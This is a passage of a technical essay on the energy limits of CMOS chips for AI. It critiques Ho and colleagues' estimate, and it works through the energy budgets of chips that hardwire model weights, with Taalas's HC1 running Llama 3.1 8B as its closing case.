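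Every switch also charges at least one wire. Ho and colleagues inferred from the H100's power, clock speed and transistor count that its wires average about 240 nanometres. That is five times the 48-nanometre gate pitch (the distance between the gates of neighbouring transistors) of a 3-nanometre process. They assumed that wires will always be about five gate pitches long. Their longest wire is based on the 38-nanometre pitch that the industry's 2022 roadmap projected for 2037. Their shortest is based on a 2.5-nanometre pitch, estimated from how small a transistor could be if its gate were one silicon lattice spacing wide.

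The 240-nanometre figure is uncertain by perhaps a factor of two. The calculation uses 1 volt for the H100, and at a more realistic 0.7 volts the wires would be twice as long. But the chip's 700 watts also power the memory, which makes the true length shorter.

The formula leaves out leakage. Ho and colleagues judged it negligible because newer transistors, in which the gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon, leak very little. At the best published leakage they cite for these transistors, the 80 billion on an H100 would lose 0.01 watts in total. If each leaked 10 nanoamperes, as older flat transistors can, the chip would draw 520 watts while idle.

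They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for every input and calculates the energy. The geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule, or about 0.21 fJ per operation, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five either way. Their summary describes this as room for a 50-fold to 1,000-fold improvement. Setting every input to its midpoint gives only 0.11 fJ per operation, about half the simulated figure, because in many draws either the transistors or the wires use far more energy than they do at the midpoint and account for most of the total.

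The published arithmetic has some errors. The ranges for wires multiply out to a best case of 1.3 × 10^19 operations per joule and a worst case of 2.4 × 10^13, but the table lists 1.3 × 10^18 and 1.5 × 10^13. The text gives the Landauer limit as 4 × 10^-21 joules, which is kT, but the limit is kT ln 2. One equation uses ten times the H100's actual number of transistors, although its result matches the correct number, and the leakage comparison uses a tenth of the chip's real speed. These errors should not affect the central estimate, because the simulation uses the input ranges.

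### How far the wires would have to improve

A 240-nanometre wire at today's capacitance per unit length and 0.7 volts uses about 24 aJ each time it charges and discharges. The midpoint wire uses 0.19 aJ, 127 times less. The lower voltage accounts for a factor of 8, the shorter wire for a factor of 5 and the lower capacitance per unit length for a factor of 3.

**Voltage** matters most because it enters the formula squared. An off transistor leaks because some electrons have enough thermal energy to cross the barrier, and lowering the gate voltage by 60 millivolts reduces that current at most tenfold at room temperature. Engineers call this the Boltzmann tyranny, as VentureBeat's *Intel looks beyond CMOS to MESO* explains. In 1972 Swanson and Meindl calculated the lowest voltage at which such transistors can still work as switches:

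minimum voltage = 2 (kT/e) ln[1 + S / (ln 10 × kT/e)]

Here e is the charge of an electron and S is the 60 millivolts. At 300 kelvin this gives 36 millivolts. (Ho and colleagues leave the logarithm out of their written formula, which would give 104 millivolts, but they use the correct 36.) At 36 millivolts, a transistor that is on carries only four times as much current as one that is off, so Ho and colleagues set their lower bound at 0.1 volts. At 0.1 volts the ratio is still at most about 46.

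Other analyses that they cite put the practical minimum voltage higher. Zhai and colleagues found in 2005 that circuits such as a 16-bit multiplier use the least energy at around 0.2 volts. Below that, the circuits run more slowly, and the extra energy lost to leakage outweighs the energy saved on switching. Datta and colleagues argued in 2022 for at least 0.5 volts, with 0.2 to keep leakage acceptable and 0.3 to deliver enough current. Manufacturers are still close to the top of the range. TSMC's 2-nanometre transistors do especially well below 0.6 volts, according to Lammers in Semiconductor Digest.

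Leakage also matters more at lower voltages. To run at useful speed on a low supply voltage, a transistor has to turn on at a lower gate voltage, and every 60 millivolts of reduction raises its leakage at least tenfold. If the turn-on voltage fell by 180 millivolts, leakage in an H100-sized chip would rise from 0.01 watts to about 4 watts at a supply of 0.245 volts. That is more than the 3.4 watts that all of the H100's 16-bit arithmetic would need at the estimated limit. Ho and colleagues restrict their conclusion about leakage to sufficiently high supply voltages, but their simulation includes voltages down to 0.1 volts.

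Slower circuits would also need more cores for the same output. Lowering the voltage and adding cores stops saving energy once every core runs at its minimum-energy voltage. King Liu (2016) labels this point "Game Over for CMOS" in *Device Challenges and Opportunities*.

**Wire capacitance** has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre since at least 2007, and the 2022 roadmap projected no reduction for 15 years. Better insulation between the wires could reduce it by at most a factor of four, and the best insulators are often too brittle to survive manufacturing. Thinner wires or wider spacing would also reduce it, but thinner wires have more resistance, which slows the signals, and wider spacing makes the wires longer.

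**Wire length** probably can't fall as far as the range allows either. Imec, a Belgian chip research centre, expects the gate pitch to stay at 42 nanometres from its A10 generation (nominally 1 nanometre) to its A5 generation (nominally 0.5 nanometres), according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. A wire five pitches long would then be 210 nanometres, which is longer than any in the range. Imec expects future density gains to come from stacking transistors vertically, which could shorten wires without reducing the pitch, so the five-pitch rule may stop holding.

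The table below shows how the result changes with these assumptions when everything else stays at its midpoint. The last column compares the result with the H100 at 16 bits, using Ho and colleagues' conversion.

| Wires | Voltage | Energy per 4-bit operation | Gain over the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's: 240 nm, 2 picofarads per cm | 0.7 V | 7.1 fJ | 6-fold |
| 210 nm, 2 picofarads per cm | 0.5 V | 3.2 fJ | 14-fold |
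| 210 nm, 2 picofarads per cm | 0.245 V | 0.81 fJ | 55-fold |
| Midpoints: 49 nm, 0.63 picofarads per cm | 0.245 V | 0.11 fJ | 410-fold |

The first row shows a sixfold gain with no improvement in technology, because the formula counts only the arithmetic, while the H100's 700 watts power the whole chip. If the wires hardly improve, a gain of 14 to 55 times looks more likely than one of 200 times.

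### Converting between 4 and 16 bits

The 200-fold figure compares a limit for 4-bit numbers with a chip measured at 16 bits. Ho and colleagues assumed that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much as a 4-bit one. This follows from long multiplication, which multiplies every bit of one number by every bit of the other. Ramkumar, Bharadwaj and Hameed (2026) point out in *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* that this is the usual energy use, not a proven minimum. Nobody has proved that the number of gates needed for multiplication must grow faster than in proportion to the number of bits.

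Real chips gain less from narrower numbers than scaling with the square of the bit width would give. NVIDIA rates its Rubin GPU at 4 million billion 16-bit operations a second, 17.5 million billion at 8 bits and 35 million billion at 4 bits, without skipping any zeros. Going from 16 bits to 4 therefore makes it 8.75 times as fast, rather than 16 times, and going from 8 bits to 4 only doubles the speed.

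Going from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers shrinks the circuit for a multiplication and addition by less than a factor of 16, for at least two reasons. A standard 16-bit floating-point number has only 11 bits of precision, so its multiplier needs 121 AND gates rather than 256, which is 7.6 times as many as the 4-bit multiplier needs. The running sum also shrinks more slowly than the numbers that go into it. Adding 4,096 products of 8 bits each takes a 20-bit sum, and the 20 full adders for that sum contain 560 transistors, more than the 4-bit multiplier.

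With a ratio of 8.75 instead of 16, the H100 would use 380 times the energy of the same 4-bit limit, rather than 207 times. Converting with 16 therefore makes the remaining room for improvement look smaller, while the optimistic wire assumptions make it look larger.

### Other estimates of the limit

Frank and Edwards (2023), in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, estimate a much higher minimum. They used the industry roadmap to estimate the energy of one logic signal, including the wires and the inputs of the gates it drives. With these included, the signal uses 30 to 40 times as much energy as the transistor channels alone. On the 2022 roadmap, the signal's energy stops falling at around 0.2 fJ by about 2030, so a single signal would use as much energy as Ho and colleagues' entire 4-bit operation.

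They estimate that ordinary CMOS has about a twofold improvement left on the roadmap and perhaps another fourfold before thermal noise becomes a problem, or about eightfold in total. They also give a range of 2 to 12 times, depending on how far the voltage can fall. At 0.245 volts, also the midpoint of Ho and colleagues' range, a signal would use about 40 aJ instead of 240. The voltage that gives the most computing per watt is lower still and would cut the signal to about 10 aJ, but each transistor channel would then hold so little energy that thermal noise could disrupt it. Their presentation argues for reversible logic, Frank's speciality, so they had a reason to stress how little ordinary chips can still improve.

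The two estimates measure somewhat different things. Frank and Edwards consider the energy of a gate, but a designer can also save energy by using fewer gates for each operation. They found that Frontier, a top-ranked supercomputer from 2022, was about 41,600 times more efficient than ASCI Red, a top-ranked one from 1997. Better devices contributed a factor of 200 and better architecture a factor of 208. If devices can improve only by another factor of 8, the remaining factor of 26 in Ho and colleagues' 207 would have to come from architecture. But Ho and colleagues' midpoint assumes about as many switches as the H100 already uses, and gets most of its gain from using less energy for each switch.

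The roadmap is the better guide for the next ten or fifteen years, because it is based on transistors and wires that manufacturers expect to make. Ho and colleagues' estimate is more useful as an upper limit on how much efficiency could improve if wires also got much better.

Ramkumar and colleagues calculated a third kind of CMOS minimum, for a neural network that lets a robot predict the results of its actions. They counted the information that passes from one predicted state to the next, at most 160 bits, and assumed at least one gate per bit. At 64 aJ per gate in a 12-nanometre process, each prediction step needs at least 0.01 pJ. A GPU used 59 billion times as much. This ratio is little help in judging what is achievable, because nobody knows a circuit that could do the network's work with 160 gates. Their minimum depends on how much information the network carries, whereas Ho and colleagues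 take the number of multiplications as given.

### How much of the gap chips have closed

NVIDIA doesn't give a Rubin GPU's power alongside these speeds, but *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*, from Tom's Hardware, puts it at roughly 1.8 kilowatts. The table uses that figure, along with Ho and colleagues' limit and their conversion between formats.

| Format | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) | Gain | Rubin's distance from the limit |
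|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.71 pJ | 0.45 pJ | 1.6-fold | 132-fold |
| 8-bit | 0.35 pJ | 0.10 pJ | 3.4-fold | 121-fold |
| 4-bit | no rating | 0.051 pJ | | 242-fold |

At 16 bits, the H100 used 207 times the minimum energy, and the industry has cut that by a factor of 1.6 in four years. The improvement at 8 bits has been larger, but the H100 started 416 times above the limit. The 4-bit result is still further from the limit than the H100 was at 16 bits, because the chip gains less from narrow numbers than the conversion predicts. All these figures are peak ratings for single chips. For a whole 100-megawatt site, NVIDIA's highest rating implies 0.05 pJ per 4-bit operation, but that rating relies on skipping zeros. The rate without skipping gives 0.07 pJ.

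Epoch AI, where Ho and colleagues worked, found in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) that efficiency across manufacturers doubles about every two years. Its 2026 page *AI energy use* still reports growth of roughly 40% a year. At that rate, Rubin's remaining 132-fold gap at 16 bits would close in about 15 years. But 16-bit efficiency grew by only about 12% a year from the H100 to Rubin, and at 12% closing the gap would take 43 years. Meta's MTIA chip already reached 2.1 trillion 16-bit operations per joule in 2024, almost the same as Rubin's 2.2 trillion. Much of the recent progress has come from narrower number formats, and there are few bits left to remove.

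Industry roadmaps do not project a return to faster progress. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS™) 2024 Edition* (2024) sets requirements for logic and memory over 15 years. In *Advanced Logic Transistor Innovation Towards "Beyond 2nm" Technology*, Hiramoto and Wakabayashi plot the roadmap's projections next to results from published chips. They find that speed and energy use are improving more slowly than before because of physical limits and the growing effect of unwanted capacitance and resistance around the transistor.

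Frank and Edwards worked out the consequences from the 2022 edition, in which energy efficiency improves only 2.03-fold between 2022 and 2037. Over the same period, more and faster transistors could let a chip do about 14.6 times as much work per unit of area, but it would need roughly 7 to 8 times the power. A 700-watt GPU of the same size would then use 5,600 watts. If the power stayed the same, a 3.18-gigahertz clock would have to slow to 440 megahertz, and the chip would do only twice as much work as before.

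### The limit in forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters use limits like this one to estimate how far AI could develop if AI systems took over AI research. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher calls a rough research note, estimates that the effective amount of computing could grow by about 12 powers of ten through better software, about 2 through better chips within the current technology, and about 5 through making more chips using energy captured on Earth. The figure for better chips comes from Ho and colleagues' 200-fold estimate.

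Forethought raises its estimate of the chip contribution to about 6 powers of ten if technology approaches the Landauer limit. This estimate assumes 10 bit erasures for each 8-bit operation. A standard 8-bit multiplier has 64 AND gates and about 56 adders, so at one erasure each it would erase about 120 bits, which would reduce the estimate to about 5 powers of ten. Reversible logic could in principle exceed both estimates.

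The precise CMOS limit makes little difference to the combined forecast. If the gain were 14-fold instead of 200-fold, the total for software and current chip technology would fall from about 14 powers of ten to about 13. The software estimate matters far more, because Forethought's range for it is 9 to 15 powers of ten.

The limit matters more for physical computing. Ho and colleagues imagined a year-long training run that used as much energy as the world consumed in 2021, about 5 × 10^20 joules. At their 16-bit limit, the run could perform about 10^35 operations, roughly 10 billion times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4. They expect a larger run to need a radical change such as adiabatic computing. With the 14-fold gain, the same energy would allow about 10^34 operations.

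### Memory and other things outside the estimate

Besides reversible, analog and in-memory designs, Ho and colleagues excluded optical links between circuits, devices that store information in an electron's spin, and carbon nanotube wires. Any of these could in principle beat the limit, so the limit applies only to improved versions of roughly today's kind of chip.

The most important omission for running a language model is the energy of moving data. Ho and colleagues used the short wires inside an arithmetic unit to represent all the wires an operation needs, although they note that memory access involves much longer ones. Reading a 4-bit weight from HBM3E takes about 28 pJ, or 65,000 times the 0.43 fJ for a multiply-accumulate at the limit. Even when 512 requests share the read, each request's share is 54 fJ, more than 100 times the energy of the arithmetic.

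Keeping the weights on the chip helps only if they are very close to the multipliers. With today's wire capacitance and a supply of 0.245 volts, sending a bit one millimetre uses up to 12 fJ. Moving a 4-bit weight more than about 9 micrometres would use more energy than the multiply-accumulate itself. Storing each weight that close to its multiplier would break Ho and colleagues' assumption that memory and logic are separate.

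## What building the weights into the chip saves, and what it leaves

Hardwiring puts each weight next to its multiplier or into the multiplier itself, but the chip can then run only one model. The idea dates from the 1980s. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1988 paper by Graf, Jackel and Hubbard on putting a neural network into silicon. Such chips had little use while each task needed its own network. Wright and colleagues argue that these chips make sense now, because one large language model can handle many tasks and developers release a new version only about once a year.

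### Four degrees of specialisation

| Chip | Where the weights are | What the owner can change |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | HBM | The program and the weights |
| Groq, Cerebras | SRAM on the chip | The program and the weights |
| Etched's Sohu, as announced in 2024 | HBM | The weights, within one type of network |
| Hardwired | The chip's physical structure | At most a small set of extra weights |

A GPU needs extra transistors to be flexible. Etched, a start-up that makes chips for language models, calculated in 2024 that an H100 has about 270,000 circuits for 16-bit multiply-adds, with about 10,000 transistors each, which together make up 3.3% of the chip's 80 billion transistors. Ho and colleagues guess that at least a third of the transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic. That is about ten times Etched's figure, so it must include many transistors that only feed the multipliers.

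The chips from Groq and Cerebras are still programmable, but they avoid HBM by keeping the weights in SRAM. One Cerebras chip is the size of a whole silicon wafer and has 40 gigabytes of SRAM. Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) points out that SRAM takes up room that could be used for arithmetic, so chips with no other memory lose throughput.

Etched's first design, Sohu, fixed the structure of the network but not its weights. It could run only transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Etched said that removing most of the control logic would keep the arithmetic units more than 90% busy, compared with about 30% on a GPU. By August 2026, the company's clusters were also running other types of network, according to StorageNewsletter's *Etched Raises $700 Million at a $21 Billion Valuation*. The new chips combine HBM with SRAM, and their arithmetic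 circuits run at less than half the voltage of most AI chips, which should cut the switching energy by more than a factor of four.

Hardwired chips fix the weights as well. The start-up Taalas has made one, HC1, with the 8 billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B built in.

### Fetching, storing and controlling

Building the weights into the chip saves the energy of fetching them. At 5 pJ per bit, reading an 8-bit weight from HBM takes 40 pJ. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for a set of chips that stores a 120-billion-weight model in metal wiring. Each chip also has an SRAM buffer that delivers 64 terabytes a second and draws 86 watts, or 0.17 pJ per bit. At that rate, reading an 8-bit weight takes 1.3 pJ. Moving the weights from HBM to SRAM therefore cuts the energy of reading them 30-fold, which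 is most of the possible saving, and keeps them rewritable. Hardwiring them removes the last 1.3 pJ, about the energy of one MAC.

Weights take up more space in SRAM than in read-only memory. An ordinary SRAM cell needs six transistors to hold one bit, plus extra circuits on the chip to write to it, while a read-only cell needs one transistor at most. Wright and colleagues cite a comparison in which rewritable cells are more than ten times larger than read-only ones. At the density of Liu and colleagues' buffer, 8 billion 8-bit weights would fill 3,400 square millimetres, about four chips the size of an H100. Read-only cells a tenth of that size would fit on less than half of one such chip. Smaller arrays also have shorter wires, which take less energy to charge. Read-only memory keeps its contents without power, whereas SRAM leaks current for as long as it holds data.

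Removing control logic saves less energy than the transistor counts suggest. At peak throughput, an H100 spends roughly 0.7 pJ on each 16-bit operation, and its arithmetic units use about 0.52 pJ of that. Removing everything else would therefore save only about a quarter of the energy at full load. Keeping the arithmetic units busy saves more, and a chip like Sohu can do that with loadable weights.

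### Multiplying by a constant

A general multiplier has to accept any two numbers. If the designer knows one of them in advance, much of the circuit becomes unnecessary. Multiplying a binary number by 4 only shifts its digits two places to the left, which a chip can do without transistors by connecting the wires to different positions. Multiplying by 5 takes a shift and an addition, because 5 is 4 + 1, and multiplying by 7 takes a shift and a subtraction, because 7 is 8 − 1.

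A 4-bit whole-number weight can take sixteen values, from −8 to 7. When the weight is built into the chip, multiplying by eight of these values (0, ±1, ±2, ±4 and −8) needs only wires, if the circuit that sums the products handles the minus signs. Multiplying by the other eight (±3, ±5, ±6 and ±7) needs a single addition or subtraction. Liu and colleagues found a similar result for a 4-bit floating-point format. Their constant multiplier needs 42.5 transistors on average, about a sixth as many as a full multiplier.

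The adder that adds each product to the running sum doesn't shrink in the same way. A constant MAC takes more than 200 transistors, of which the adder and its support account for about 160. A full multiplier of about 255 transistors with the same adder would take about 415. Fixing the weight therefore removes about five-sixths of the multiplier's transistors but only about half of the MAC's.

Building in the weights changes one input to Ho and colleagues' estimate of the CMOS limit, the number of transistor switches. Their midpoint is 300 switches per operation, or 600 per MAC. A constant MAC with 200 transistors would make 20 switches if a tenth of them changed state, or 200 if all did, which is 3 to 30 times fewer than the midpoint. If the energy per switch and the length of the wires stayed the same, the limit would fall from 0.43 fJ per weight to between 0.014 and 0.14 fJ. The transistor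 count assumes 4-bit activations, and wider activations would need larger circuits.

Constant multipliers also take up a lot of area, because each one serves only its own weight, while a GPU uses the same multiplier for billions of weights in turn. The constant multipliers that Liu and colleagues laid out for a matrix of 1,024 by 128 weights took 14.3 times the area of an SRAM that could store those weights. At the 138 million transistors per square millimetre that they give for a 5-nanometre process, 8 billion constant MACs would need about 11,600 square millimetres, or 14 chips the size of an H100. All those transistors leak current, even when idle.

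### Weights in mask ROM

Mask ROM is a compromise in which the weights are permanent but many of them share a multiplier. A mask-ROM array is a grid of row and column wires with room for a transistor at each crossing. The pattern on one photomask determines which transistors connect to their column wire, and so which cells read as 1. Reading a weight still requires charging wires, but they are short when the array is small and next to the multiplier. One 28-nanometre chip that Wright and colleagues cite, which combines ROM and SRAM, stores 8,928 kilobits per square millimetre. At that density, even in this fairly old process, a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B would need about 3,600 square millimetres.

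Building in simpler weights saves more. *BitROM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip for models whose weights can only be −1, 0 or +1. The chip adds, subtracts or skips each activation, so it doesn't need multipliers for the weights. Each transistor in the array stores two weights, or about 3.2 bits, and SRAM would need 19 transistors to store as much. The chip keeps the KV cache in DRAM built into the processor.

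Some designs keep a few weights adjustable, because the owner may want to adapt the model to a new task. LoRA, a common way to do this, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set that corrects their output. For phones and similar devices, *ROMA* (2025) describes a grid of units, each with a ROM part for the original model and an SRAM part for the LoRA weights and the KV cache. A row of separate units in the middle of the grid handles operations that don't involve a matrix.

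*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* proposes constant multipliers for a 7-billion-weight model in a 28-nanometre process. Its simulations give 243 logic gates per MAC, compared with 1,180 for a general 8-bit design, and 4.05 pJ per MAC, compared with 201 pJ for a GPU, but neither comparison is strong evidence for hardwiring.

The gate count compares hardwired 4-bit weights with general 8-bit ones, so part of the saving comes from using narrower numbers. The baseline also looks too high. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* puts an 8-bit multiplier at 200 to 300 gates. With the same adder and register as the hardwired version, a general MAC would have about 340 gates, only 1.4 times as many as the hardwired one. Fang Li, the author, also tested circuits on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable logic. A single hardwired neuron with 64 inputs used 1.81 times fewer logic blocks than a general one.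 But a whole hardwired network with 16,384 weights used 15 times more blocks than a version that kept its weights in memory, and it didn't fit on the chip.

In the energy comparison, the GPU uses 201 pJ per MAC, of which 160 go to reading the weight from DRAM and another 40 to moving data across the chip. The comparison assigns all of this energy to a single request, as does the paper's figure of 2.24 joules per token. If 64 requests shared those 200 pJ, the GPU would use about 4.1 pJ per MAC, almost exactly as much as the hardwired chip. The GPU has the advantage of a newer manufacturing process.

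The proposed chip is also too small for the simulated design, which gives each weight its own circuit of 243 gates. Its 3,680 square millimetres of silicon leave about half a square micrometre per weight, enough for roughly one simple gate. At the 10 nanowatts of leakage per gate that the simulation assumes, 243 gates for each of 7 billion weights would leak 17 kilowatts. A chip of the stated size would have to store the weights in ROM and share arithmetic circuits among them, so the simulated energy wouldn't apply to it.

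Li estimates a gain of only 10 to 15 times for the whole system, including the laptop processor that handles attention. That estimate compares the system's 7 to 12 watts with a GPU's 200 to 300 watts but ignores how many more tokens the GPU produces. At 20 tokens a second, the system uses 0.35 to 0.6 joules per token, or 50 to 86 pJ per weight used, while the B200 serving Qwen 3 32B used 4.7 pJ per weight. An ordinary laptop serving one person is a fairer comparison because it can't share its weight fetches among users. Reading the same 4-bit weights from the laptop's DRAM would take 0.56 joules per token, and attention would take another 0.25 to 0.5 joules. Hardwiring the weights would roughly halve that total.

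### What the chip still has to do

Hardwiring the weights doesn't help with activations. The largest share of these is the KV cache, which has to stay in rewritable memory. Attention also multiplies activations by each other, which takes general multipliers. The chip still has to compute nonlinear functions, such as the one that turns attention scores into proportions, and exchange data with other chips when the model is too big for one.

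The Immutable Tensor Architecture leaves most of this work to the laptop's processor. The hardwired chip has no rewritable memory and computes only the products with the weights. About 830 kilobytes of activations cross between the chip and the processor for each token. Li estimates that each token takes 64 microseconds on the hardwired part and 50 to 100 milliseconds for attention on an ordinary laptop processor, so attention limits the system to 10 to 20 tokens a second.

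Liu and colleagues put everything on their own chips, and their power simulation gives a good breakdown of what is left:

| Part of the chip | Power | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hardwired weights and their arithmetic | 77 W | 25% |
| SRAM buffer, mainly for the KV cache | 86 W | 28% |
| Interface to HBM | 63 W | 20% |
| Links to other chips | 50 W | 16% |
| Attention and nonlinear functions | 33 W | 11% |

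Even if the hardwired part used no energy, the chip would still need three-quarters of its power. The hardwired part's share is low partly because the model is a mixture of experts, so most of the hardwired circuits are idle for any given token.

### Worked example: Llama 3.1 8B

Suppose that a chip runs Llama 3.1 8B with 8-bit weights in HBM, at 5 pJ per bit read and 1 pJ per MAC. Each request has a context of 2,000 earlier tokens, with the KV cache stored as 16-bit numbers. The energy of generating one token has four main parts:

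- Reading all the weights takes 8 billion × 8 bits × 5 pJ = 320 millijoules (mJ). Requests in the same batch share this.
- Multiplying by the weights takes 8 billion MACs, or 8 mJ.
- The model stores 65,536 numbers for each earlier token, so reading the KV cache takes 2,000 × 65,536 × 16 bits × 5 pJ, or about 10 mJ.
- Attention over the cached keys and values takes about 0.5 billion MACs, or 0.5 mJ.

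The example leaves out prompt processing, leakage, cooling and idle circuits, so real systems use more energy. For the rows with SRAM, it takes the figure of 0.17 pJ per bit from Liu and colleagues' buffer.

| Arrangement | Weight fetch | Arithmetic with weights | KV cache reads | Attention arithmetic | Total | Per weight used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in HBM, one request | 320 mJ | 8 mJ | 10.5 mJ | 0.5 mJ | 339 mJ | 42 pJ |
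| Weights in HBM, batch of 64 | 5 mJ | 8 mJ | 10.5 mJ | 0.5 mJ | 24 mJ | 3.0 pJ |
| Hardwired weights, cache in HBM | 0 | 8 mJ | 10.5 mJ | 0.5 mJ | 19 mJ | 2.4 pJ |
| The same, with free arithmetic on weights | 0 | 0 | 10.5 mJ | 0.5 mJ | 11 mJ | 1.4 pJ |
| Weights and cache in SRAM, one request | 10.7 mJ | 8 mJ | 0.35 mJ | 0.5 mJ | 19.6 mJ | 2.4 pJ |
| Hardwired weights, cache in SRAM | 0 | 8 mJ | 0.35 mJ | 0.5 mJ | 8.9 mJ | 1.1 pJ |
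| The same, with free arithmetic on weights | 0 | 0 | 0.35 mJ | 0.5 mJ | 0.9 mJ | 0.11 pJ |

Removing the weight fetch reduces the energy 18-fold for a single request, but only about 1.3-fold at a batch of 64, because the 64 requests already share the 320 mJ fetch. Also removing the energy of the arithmetic on the weights brings the reduction at that batch size to about 2.2-fold, and the KV cache then accounts for nearly all the remaining energy.

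The saving doesn't depend much on the energy per bit assumed for HBM. Published values run from 3.4 to 11.7 pJ per bit, and across that range the saving at a batch of 64 stays between 1.2-fold and 1.4-fold, because the KV cache is also read from HBM.

### Does fetching weights dominate?

Liu and colleagues justify hardwiring partly by saying that fetching weights consumes most of the system's power during decode. In the example, this is true for batches of up to 16 requests, but at a batch of 64, fetching weights takes 21% of the energy.

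Prompts further reduce the share of energy spent fetching weights, because all the tokens of a prompt can use the same fetch. In a case Etched gives, one pass through a 70-billion-weight model processes a 2,048-token prompt for one user and generates one token each for 127 others. The pass needs about 152 trillion MACs but reads only 140 gigabytes of weights and 72 gigabytes of KV cache. Using the example's energy figures, the arithmetic takes 152 joules, the weights 5.6 and the cache 2.9, so fetching the weights takes about 3.5% of the total. Etched had a reason to play down the memory bottleneck, since its Sohu chip kept the weights in HBM, and it chose a benchmark with 16 times as many prompt tokens as reply tokens. However, chatbots and coding tools often do have long prompts.

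Liu and colleagues' claim holds up better for mixture-of-experts models like theirs. Their model divides many of its weights into 128 groups per layer, called experts, and uses only 4 of them for each token. In a batch of 64 requests, an average of only two use any given expert and share the fetch of its weights. At 4 bits per weight, the fetch still takes about 10 pJ for each weight used, roughly ten times the energy of the MAC. Sharing each fetch 64 ways would take a batch of about 2,000 requests. Hardwiring therefore saves the most energy when batches are small or each request uses only a small part of a large model.

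### Moving the KV cache onto the chip

Moving the KV cache from HBM to SRAM cuts the energy of reading it from 10.5 to 0.35 mJ per token. A hardwired chip with its cache in SRAM uses 8.9 mJ per token, 2.7 times less than the batch of 64 with everything in HBM. Arithmetic on the weights is now 90% of the total, so constant multipliers make a large difference. If they halve that arithmetic, the total falls to 4.9 mJ, and the saving over the HBM batch rises to almost 5-fold. If the arithmetic used no energy, the saving would be 27-fold. A chip with both its weights and its cache in SRAM uses 19.6 mJ per token for a single request. Hardwiring saves 2.2-fold compared with that chip, or 4-fold with constant multipliers.

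The cache is hard to fit on the chip. Each request with 2,000 tokens of context needs 262 megabytes of cache, which would fill about 110 square millimetres at the density of Liu and colleagues' buffer. Caches for 64 requests would fill 7,100 square millimetres, the area of nearly nine H100 chips.

A hardwired chip may need a large batch to stay busy, even though it has no weight fetches to share. If every layer has its own circuits, a single request uses one layer at a time while the others leak power. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so it takes at least 32 requests to keep them all working, and the caches for those requests would fill about 3,600 square millimetres. Liu and colleagues divide each of their model's 36 layers into six steps, so it takes 216 requests to fill their chips. Any cache data that doesn't fit in the SRAM goes to HBM.

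Li suggests adding 256 megabytes of on-chip DRAM to the Immutable Tensor Architecture to hold 2,000 tokens of context. The design runs Llama 2 7B, which stores four times as many numbers per token as Llama 3.1 8B. A 2,000-token cache would therefore fit only at about 4 bits per number, but the design uses 16.

Hardwiring the weights saves a smaller share of the energy when contexts are longer. With 32,000 tokens of context, Llama 3.1 8B needs 4.2 gigabytes of cache per request, and reading it from HBM takes 168 mJ for each new token. In a batch of 64, hardwiring the weights would then save less than 3% of the energy. The attention arithmetic, which needs general multipliers, would take as much energy as all the arithmetic on the weights.

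## Taalas's HC1, a chip with Llama 3.1 8B built in

The Toronto start-up Taalas has built Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the worked example, into a working chip called HC1. By the company's figures, the chip uses about 12 mJ per token, or 1.5 pJ per weight used. GPUs that serve many requests at once use roughly three times as much energy per weight. A popular claim of a much larger advantage, 73 times the speed for a tenth of the power, compares HC1's total output with the speed one user gets from a GPU.

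### What is on the chip

Taalas calls HC1 a technology demonstrator. TSMC makes it in a 6-nanometre process. The chip measures 815 square millimetres, close to the largest a factory can print in one piece, and has 53 billion transistors. A team of 24 people developed it for about $30 million, according to the company's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic.

The chip has two kinds of memory, according to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), which draws on an interview with Bajic and his head of products, Paresh Kharya. A mask-ROM array holds the model's weights, and an SRAM array holds the KV cache and any LoRA weights the owner adds. There is no HBM, so the cache has to fit in the SRAM. The owner can choose how much context the chip keeps.

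HC1 discards most of the weights' precision. Bajic says in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the chip combines 3-bit and 6-bit weights because no standard for such narrow formats existed when the design began. Narrow weights also help the model fit on the chip. At 3 bits each, 8 billion weights take up 24 billion bits. SRAM would need 144 billion transistors to hold them, nearly three times as many as the chip has. Ordinary mask ROM, with one transistor per bit, would need at least 24 billion, almost half the chip's total, not counting those used for arithmetic.

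### A weight and its multiplier in one transistor

Taalas says it needs far fewer transistors. Bajic told The Next Platform that a single transistor can "store four bits away and do the multiply related to it". (The company's second-generation chips use a four-bit format, while HC1's basic format is three bits.) He said the method is fully digital, which would rule out multiplying with analog voltages or currents, but he didn't want to reveal how it works.

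One digital arrangement would fit his description. Suppose that a 3-bit weight can be any whole number from −4 to 3, and that the activation is 5. The possible products are −20, −15, −10, −5, 0, 5, 10 and 15. A circuit at the edge of the array could compute all eight and send each along its own wire, one binary digit at a time. A cell with a weight of 3 would then need only one transistor, connected to the wire that carries 15. When the chip selects the cell, the transistor passes the 15 to an adder. The connection stores the weight and also picks out the right product, so the cell doesn't need its own multiplier. Each activation in Llama 3.1 8B is multiplied by at least a thousand weights in the same matrix, which could all share one set of eight products. A 6-bit weight could use two cells, one for each half of its digits.

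Taalas changes only two layers of metal to put a new model on the chip. This suggests that the wiring holds the weights and that the transistors are the same for every model, though the actual design may be quite different.

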